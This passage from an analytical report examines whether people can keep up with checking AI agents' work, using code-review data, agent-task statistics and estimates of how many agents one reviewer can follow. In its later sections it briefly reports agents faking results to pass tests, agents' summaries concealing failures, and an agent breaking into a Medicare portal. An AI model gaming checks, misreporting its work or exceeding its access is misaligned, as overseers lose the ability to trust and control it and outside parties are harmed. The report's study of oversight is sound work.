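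The decline after mid-January could reflect changes in who used Claude Code and for what, rather than less trust in agents. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers took as many turns in total as the existing users but none of their turns were long, the 99.9th percentile for everybody would equal the 99.8th percentile for the existing users. It would therefore fall even if the existing users kept the same habits. Anthropic also suspects that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, reads the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. If so, the trend may have recovered, but the chart ends too soon to tell.

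Clock time is also a poor measure of how much people delegate. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and a company can shorten a turn by dividing the work among several agents. Turns could stay at 45 minutes for years while the work in each one grew tenfold. Anthropic's later count of actions and words per prompt is more useful for someone trying to keep up with the agents.

### Interventions inside AI companies

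OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

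Fitting METR's curve through the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is one doubling every five months. The calculation is crude because it treats each range as a single length, but it puts OpenAI's agents far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview on its tests.

In OpenAI's first report, in September, people had intervened in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

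In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

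His figures give companies a strong reason to keep people involved, but don't show that those people can keep up. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use more than doubled, to $23,000. One month's growth may not last, but it is much faster than the growth in task length, which doubles every five months. A researcher who starts more agents could easily fall behind them while they still need frequent help.

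Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of work that Claude "leads". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share was 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic also reported about 30,000 agents running at once. If each agent took 60 steps an hour and each step took 30 seconds to check, checking every step would require 15,000 people on duty.

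All these figures come from the companies. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and both companies have commercial reasons to show that their agents are useful. METR's examination of Anthropic offers a partial outside check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

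METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public version had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Anthropic's staff step in, or how much they check when they do.

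## How much agent work people can check

Code review usually leaves a record that can show how much people check. When developers finish a change, they open a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before the change becomes part of the program. The record includes who responded and when, but not how carefully they read.

### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later the staff had roughly met that goal, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

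| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole now produces 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but has only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests with no human reviewer has risen from about 11% to about 32%, so the number of changes that no person reviewed has risen roughly ninefold.

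Over the same period, the number of pull requests with written comments rose from 39 to about 65, a factor of 1.7, which is little more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Visible reviewing therefore grew with the number of reviewers but hardly at all with the amount of work.

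Review also got slower. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. These times include waiting, so they don't show that anyone spent longer reading. Of the pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 hours before volumes rose. The company's overall times improved in 2026 only because more pull requests were merged without written comments.

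Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't prove that people kept checking thoroughly. Lenient reviewers would also produce a steady merge rate. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices that it is bad, and they may repair it with a new pull request instead. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but the data can't show whether the bugs were old or new. Neither reverts nor quick fixes capture undiscovered security holes or unmaintainable code.

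The automated reviewers may also have caught many of the defects that people used to catch. In that case the software would be as good as before, but the staff would know less about what was in it.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand lines as before. On pull requests with signs of AI use, they wrote 36% as many. Reviewers therefore seem to have written about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. Wordier code would explain part of the fall in comments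 per line, because reviewers have less to say about each line.

Other studies find even less review of agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, and agents wrote 72% of the recorded review comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no comment or review from anyone else. But a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so these percentages overstate how much work nobody looked at.

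### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

If people checked all the extra code written with AI tools, one would expect the checking to create a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for such bottlenecks among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits by about 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and releases (published versions) by 30%.

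| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents that developers supervise as they work | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

The headline comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The 180% rise in commits includes work by agents that work alone, which can't publish releases themselves and so add nothing to the 30% rise in releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, pull requests by 77% and releases by 30%. Proportionally, the gain shrinks about as much between commits and pull requests as it does between pull requests and releases.

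Review by colleagues can therefore explain at most about half of the gap. Developers also have to check their own agents' code before they propose it, which may account for some of the earlier loss. But there are many other possible causes. For example, somebody has to decide what to build, and a team that publishes once a month can put twice as many changes into each version without publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in general and don't isolate the effect of review.

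Their model shows how severe such bottlenecks could be. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly output depends on the earlier stage, and σ measures how easily more of that stage's output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Even if A is infinite, G is only 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so unlimited code would increase the next stage's output by only 59%.

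Agents have already exceeded this limit at some stages, because they do more than write lines of code. The model also assumes that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, but about a third of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied had no human reviewer. Review limits output only while a company requires it, and a company under pressure to produce more can relax the requirement.

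### How checking fails before it stops

In the formula for review load, L = N × r × q × t, reviewers can shorten the time per check, t, so it is not a fixed property of the work. Someone with twice as much to check can spend half as long on each item, and L will stay below H even though the checking has become worse.

At the company with the doubled output, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many pull requests, and the median pull request was 1.7 times as long. If reviewers spent the same total time on review as before, a rough calculation suggests they had only about 36% as much time for each line.

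Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways people stop paying attention without deciding to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes this worse, because people who see an AI's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Routine approvals also encourage quick, habitual judgments, and people find it hard to switch to careful analysis mid-task. If one approval request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user sees 60 an hour, the user will spend about 17 hours approving harmless requests for each dangerous one.

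Users also have a conflict of interest, because the person approving an agent's steps usually wants its work finished and every refusal delays that. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. So a company can improve checking by holding reviewers accountable, but reviewers still won't have more time to check.

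Reviewers can also lose track of what an agent is doing and why. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues summarise, experienced developers who oversee coding agents often rely on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests miss something, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

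Skills take longer to fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation gives operators less practice, but they must still take over when something difficult happens. In the most relevant recent study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the library, reading code and finding errors, all of which a reviewer needs to do. The AI group did not save a significant amount of time on average. The experiment tested people learning something new, so it doesn't show how quickly an expert's existing skills decline.

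Other evidence is weaker. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of them and had less connected brain activity, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers can use people's approvals to train later models, and careless approvals could teach a model that careless work is acceptable.

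*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. Once reviewers are fully occupied, more warnings don't lead to more interventions. Reviewers can suddenly fall behind. Suppose a reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the agents double their activity for one hour. That hour creates 1.8 hours of checking, which leaves the reviewer 48 minutes behind. When activity returns to normal, the reviewer has only six spare minutes an hour and needs eight hours to catch up. Until then every verdict arrives late, and the reviewer will be tempted to clear the backlog by approving it.

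Bodkin and colleagues quote two people at AI companies who say they no longer follow their work closely. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote in 2026 that he barely looked at raw code any more and that colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual impressions from people who chose to speak, but they match the decline in written comments elsewhere.

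### How many agents one person can follow

None of these studies measured how fast a person can review code carefully, so any estimate rests on assumptions. Software engineers commonly advise reading no more than a few hundred lines an hour. The estimates here use 200 to 400 lines and assume that a reviewer can concentrate for 45 minutes of every hour, leaving the rest for breaks and bursts of activity.

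At those speeds, carefully reading everything the company's average developer produced in a month would have taken 13 to 26 hours before the AI push and 31 to 63 hours after it. If every developer had read one colleague's work, reading would have gone from taking up roughly a tenth of a 160-hour month to between a fifth and two-fifths. Few employers would accept that much reviewing, which helps explain why reviewers commented on a smaller share of the work.

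The number of agents one person can follow is the time available (H) divided by the checking time each agent needs (r × q × t), or N = H/(r × q × t). The table applies this formula to several ways of supervising, with H set to 0.75. The second and third rows use figures from the Bun port, in which 64 agents averaged about 60 merged lines an hour each, if all of them ran throughout, and about 1,200 each at the peak.

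| What the reviewer checks | Amount per agent | Time needed | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 60 steps an hour | 15 to 60 seconds each | 0.75 to 3 |
| Every line, at Bun's average pace | 60 lines an hour | 9 to 18 seconds each | 2.5 to 5 |
| Every line, at Bun's peak pace | 1,200 lines an hour | 9 to 18 seconds each | about 0.1 to 0.25 |
| Each finished change of 61 lines | one every 30 minutes to two hours | 9 to 18 minutes each | 1 to 10 |
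| Irreversible actions only | 0.8% of 60 steps an hour | 2 to 10 minutes each | 9 to 47 |

One person can probably follow one to five coding agents, most likely two or three. Davenport's limit of about ten is possible if each agent takes two hours per change and the reviewer reads quickly. Danjou's figure of ten assumes three-minute checks, but reading a 61-line change in that time requires a pace of over 1,200 lines an hour, at least three times the careful pace assumed here.

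Switching between agents further reduces how many a reviewer can check. If the reviewer needs five minutes to remember what an agent was doing before reading each change, and each agent finishes a change every half hour, the range falls from 1.2–2.5 agents to about 1–1.6. The assumption of 45 productive minutes an hour is also optimistic for a whole working day.

Finding enough reviewers is even harder when agents run day and night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes about four people working 40 hours each. If the reviewer on duty can follow three agents, the company needs about four reviewers for every three agents.

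The estimate applies to agents that write code at these speeds. One person could follow more agents that mostly wait for slow experiments, because they take fewer steps. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as following an agent, as the last row of the table shows. Someone who approves irreversible actions for 40 agents may prevent a lot of damage but won't know what most of them are doing.

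### When checking is cheaper than doing

One objection is that people rarely need to read everything. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and the same is true of a lot of the work companies give to agents. If tests, formal proofs or good summaries can replace most of the reading, one person could supervise far more than five agents.

The argument is strongest when a computer can check the result and only the result matters. Software can verify every step of a formal proof, however long an agent took to find it. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Bun's existing tests gave Sumner a similar advantage.

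Longer tasks make agents easier to supervise when people check only the results. If agents deliver one result every eight hours instead of every hour, and a result takes no longer to check, one person can supervise eight times as many agents. Reading each agent's steps would take as long as before, because the agent would still produce as many steps an hour.

Few kinds of work can be checked automatically. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls software engineering the exception, because programs can verify its outputs and errors appear quickly. Checking legal work requires the judgment of a qualified lawyer. A long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with, and an early mistake affects every later step.

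Tests also cover only what the people who wrote them thought of, and agents sometimes learn to pass them without doing the work, for example by faking a result or delivering an incomplete program that satisfies the checks. Stricter tests can catch some of this, but somebody has to write and review them. If an agent writes the tests, a person still has to check them.

Checking only the result isn't enough when an agent can reach other people's data, money or computer systems, because a correct result is no evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, its figures on medical spending could have been entirely accurate, and a reviewer who checked only those figures would have missed the harm the agent did in getting them.

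People also need to understand the process in AI research. A flaw in the code or data used to train a model can become part of the model. Bodkin and colleagues note that such flaws may be impossible to detect afterwards and expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain the model. AI research is also the work that AI companies are automating fastest.

Summaries could help with both kinds of work. A 200-word summary of the 2,400 words that an average Claude Code prompt produces would let a reviewer cover about 12 times as much, but this would help only if the summaries were reliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures and their stated reasoning did not match what had driven their actions. A reviewer can compare some summaries with the full record, but this catches only fairly common errors. A summary helps a reviewer catch a rare, serious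 action only if whatever wrote it recognised the action as serious.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing whether people still understand the work, without requiring them to read all of it. In their proposed comprehension audits, independent experts would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain its design, code and results without help from AI. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because experts often don't know. If they couldn't explain the research, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until they could.

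A company wouldn't need many audits to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of its projects would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability P is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

A company needs to audit 17 projects to have a 99% chance of finding one that fails if a quarter of all projects would fail, and 90 if only one in 20 would.

Nobody has tried these audits at an AI company. They would show whether staff had lost their understanding of the work, but would not help anyone stop an agent in time. The auditors would also need to know as much as the researchers they question, and such people are already scarce.
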